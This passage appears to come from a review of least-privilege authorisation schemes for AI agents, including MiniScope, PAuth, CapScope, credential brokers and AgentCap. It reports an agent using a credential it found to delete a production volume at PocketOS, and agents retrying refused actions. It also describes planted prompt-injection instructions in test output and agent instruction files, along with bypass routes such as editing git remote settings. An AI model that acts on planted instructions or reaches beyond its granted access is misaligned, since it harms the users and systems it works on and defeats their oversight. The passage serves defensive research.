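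The permissions are minimal for the plan, but the untrusted agent writes the plan. If planted text makes the agent add a deletion, MiniScope will calculate the smallest permission that allows it, and only the user can stop the deletion. Once the user has approved sending email, MiniScope doesn't limit the recipients. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the smallest set is unique. Two sets might tie for smallest but allow different actions, and then the calculation gives no reason to prefer one.

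Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on the scopes of ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox, using requests written by a language model. Commercial models asked to choose the scopes directly reached 70–83% optimality, while open models reached 20–34%. MiniScope finds the optimum by design, so this comparison measures the models' errors and can't show that its definition of sensitivity matches real danger. More usefully, the method found excess permissions in six real connectors between AI assistants and other services.

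### PAuth: exact operations from the user's request

OAuth can give an agent permission to transfer money, but it can't limit the agent to one payment whose amount depends on data from another bank. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents PAuth, which is designed for such cases. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000.

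1. The user signs the request, and Citi and Chase both receive it.
2. Each bank uses a language model to translate the request into a short program. Ordinary software then extracts the call that the bank should expect.
3. Citi tells the agent that the balance is $1,200 and signs this value together with a record of where it came from.
4. Chase verifies the signature, checks that 1,200 > 1,000 and calculates 1,200 / 4 = 300.
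5. Chase accepts a payment of $300 to Citi. For any other amount or recipient, it asks the user.

The team tested PAuth on AuthBench, their collection of tasks from AgentDojo and some new shopping tasks. Yan and colleagues have a separate benchmark of the same name. With the original wording of the requests, PAuth allowed 71 of the 100 tasks and asked the user about the other 29. It allowed all 100 without interruption after the researchers rewrote unclear requests to include every necessary value, such as the amount in a request to update a rent payment.

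PAuth also blocked all 634 calls that departed from the tasks, such as payments to the wrong person. It blocked a call by asking the user to approve it, so someone who approves prompts out of habit could still let it through. The check requires exact values, so a call with a changed amount will fail as long as the program from step 2 is right. The perfect score therefore mainly shows that the model, usually GPT-4.1 (2025), translated these requests correctly. Sharma and colleagues wrote the clearer requests and the off-task calls themselves.

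This design suits coding tasks less well. If a value depends on a language model's output, PAuth can't predict it and prompts the user. When a developer types "fix the failing tests", the model writes the text of every edit, so PAuth would have to prompt the developer about each one. Opening a pull request is easier to authorise, provided the developer specifies the repository, branches, title and description.

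### CapScope: different authority for different agents

Large coding tasks often involve several agents. If they all share one set of rules, each agent gets every permission that any of them needs. CapScope, which Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) describe in *Authority Is Not a String*, gives each agent its own set of rules.

Before any agent reads the project's contents, a model sees the user's request and the file names and predicts which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code turns this prediction into a fixed limit on permissions. A coordinating agent can then give other agents permissions within that limit. The agent that repairs the code can edit source files, but the agent that runs the tests can't, so it can't follow an instruction planted in the test output to change a source file.

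Bouras and colleagues (2026) tested this with shell commands and file edits on five small Python projects, each with one bug. They planted an instruction in one of five places, including documentation, source comments and test output. They ran each combination of project and place three times under each of four sets of rules, for 300 runs with Qwen3.5-Flash.

| Rules | Attacks that succeeded | Repairs completed | Mean time |
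|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| A fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One rule set for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| A separate set for each agent (CapScope) | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The fixed list hardly helped, because the planted instructions asked for ordinary actions, such as writing to a project file, which no general list would forbid. Under CapScope, the model still attempted the planted action in 34 runs, so the check kept the success rate low, not the model's caution. All three successful attacks came from a file of instructions for agents, which the coordinating agent reads. CapScope's remaining weaknesses are permissions that are too broad and planted text that influences which permissions the coordinator grants.

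Of CapScope's seven failed repairs, two failed because the initial prediction had left out a permission they needed. In two others, the agent running the tests suggested the right edit, but the coordinator didn't pass it to an agent that could make it. The other three passed their tests but reached the time limit. Agents often repeated a refused action, which explains some of the extra time. The median was 208 seconds, well below the mean.

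Of these experiments, this one is the most relevant to coding agents because it used a real shell and real files. But Bouras and colleagues wrote both the tasks and the attacks, used one model, and tested only 25 combinations of project and attack location. A larger job, such as updating many dependencies, would probably reveal more gaps in the initial prediction.

### Why shell commands are harder to govern

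A typed tool puts each argument in a separate field, and its own code determines what it does. But a shell command is a small program written as text, so CapScope has to split chained commands, reject any that insert the output of another command, and compare the start of each remaining command with a list. Permission to run `pytest`, which runs Python tests, then doesn't cover a different command added after it.

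As with `npm test`, the text of a `pytest` command doesn't show what the tests will do. CapScope also allows search commands such as `grep`, which can read files outside the folders the agent's file tool may open. Bouras and colleagues therefore recommend a sandbox as well.

A command's text may also not show where the command sends data. In the pull request example, the tool receives the repository's name as an argument. `git push origin` gives only a nickname, `origin`, and Git looks up the address in a settings file. If the agent can edit that file, the same command can upload code somewhere else. A check would have to find the real address and prevent it from changing before the command runs. It's simpler to give the shell no GitHub token and make the agent upload through a typed tool.

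### Short-lived credentials from a separate service

A credential broker is a service that keeps powerful credentials away from the programs that need them and issues limited ones for particular jobs. *Decoupling Identity from Access* (2025) describes brokers for systems that build and release software, where each token belongs to one job and lasts for minutes. An agent's harness could similarly identify itself to a broker and request an action, and the broker would check the request against its rules before issuing a token. For the pull request, the token might allow one pull request in `acme/shop` within the next 30 seconds.

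A narrow token limits what the agent can do once it reaches GitHub, which a sandbox does not. A short lifetime also makes forgotten tokens less dangerous. If the token that the PocketOS agent found had expired, Railway would have refused it.

However, expiry alone gives little protection during a task. Railway deleted the PocketOS volume in nine seconds, less than the lifetime of any token discussed here. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) uses tokens that last 60 seconds for Kubernetes, which manages containers, and 900 seconds where nothing shorter is available. In one of Suresh and Gao's scenarios, a limit on lifetime and number of uses let eight calls through before the allowance ran out, because it couldn't distinguish legitimate calls from malicious ones.

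A broker also can't issue a narrower token than the remote service supports. For a service such as Railway, the broker would have to keep the full token and check each request itself. Similarly, AgentCap's policy engine issues a signed permission for each tool call, and a gateway verifies the permission before forwarding the call. In a sample rule for bank transfers, the permission lasts 30 seconds and can be used only once.

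If an agent passes a permission to another agent, AgentCap keeps the action and resource the same. Let b be the number of uses allowed, e the expiry time and d the number of further times agents can pass the permission on. The new values must satisfy

b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d.

The receiving agent can therefore never gain more uses or more time than the sender had.

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) includes a design that requires proof of a private key as well as a token, so a thief can't use the token alone. The design passed all eight checks the researchers specified in advance, including one with a stolen token and one with a reused proof. These checks show that the mechanism works as intended, but not that it would restrain a manipulated agent, which can still make requests through software that has the key. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) combines this kind of key requirement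 with narrower tokens for each agent, so that a manipulated agent can use only what the broker granted it.

An agent can also keep permissions it no longer needs. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call correctly from keeping to least privilege over time. For coding agents, *Lingering Authority* (2026) proposes withdrawing a temporary permission as soon as the reason for it ends. For example, once the agent has opened the pull request, it no longer needs permission to commit to the branch, even if the token is still valid.

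There is little evidence for short-lived credentials in agents. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) places only two papers in its category for identity and credential delegation. In a larger test, AgentCap (2026) reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 45.63% to 5.09% with GPT-4o and from 33.23% to zero with GPT-5.4. But AgentCap also checks where sensitive arguments came from and which other permissions the agent holds, and the benchmark didn't test the short lifetime separately.

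The argument for withholding credentials is stronger than the measurements. Noyan reasons that an agent can't misuse a credential that nobody issued, however capable the agent becomes. This holds only if the agent can't find another credential with the same permission, and the agent at PocketOS did find one.

### How much legitimate work the checks disrupted

Surapani and colleagues write that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate least privilege for agents, and recommend measuring wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks. The available figures measure different kinds of disruption.

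| System | Who wrote the rules | Who wrote the test | Legitimate work lost or interrupted | Tools tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | A model, with some general rules from the researchers | Other researchers | 13 fewer of 97 tasks completed, in the competitors' rerun | Office, banking and travel |
| MiniScope | Software, from existing OAuth scopes | The same researchers, with requests from a model | Confirmation rate of 18–60% in simulated Gmail use | Office applications |
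| PAuth | A model, with the results checked by the researchers | The same researchers, who extended AgentDojo | User asked about 0 of 100 rewritten tasks and 29 of 100 originals | Office, banking, travel and shopping |
| CapScope | A model, with limits applied by the researchers' code | The same researchers | 4 fewer of 75 repairs completed than with no rules | Shell and files |
| AgentCap | The researchers | Other researchers | 3 fewer of 97 AgentDojo tasks completed with GPT-4o, 7 fewer with GPT-5.4 | Office, banking and travel |

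None of these figures measures how many legitimate actions were refused. An agent may finish a task another way after a wrongful refusal, so the number of lost tasks can be much lower than the number of wrongful refusals. Some lost tasks may also have failed by chance. In AgentCap's separate controlled scenarios, the system refused no legitimate operations, but Suresh and Gao wrote both the scenarios and the rules.
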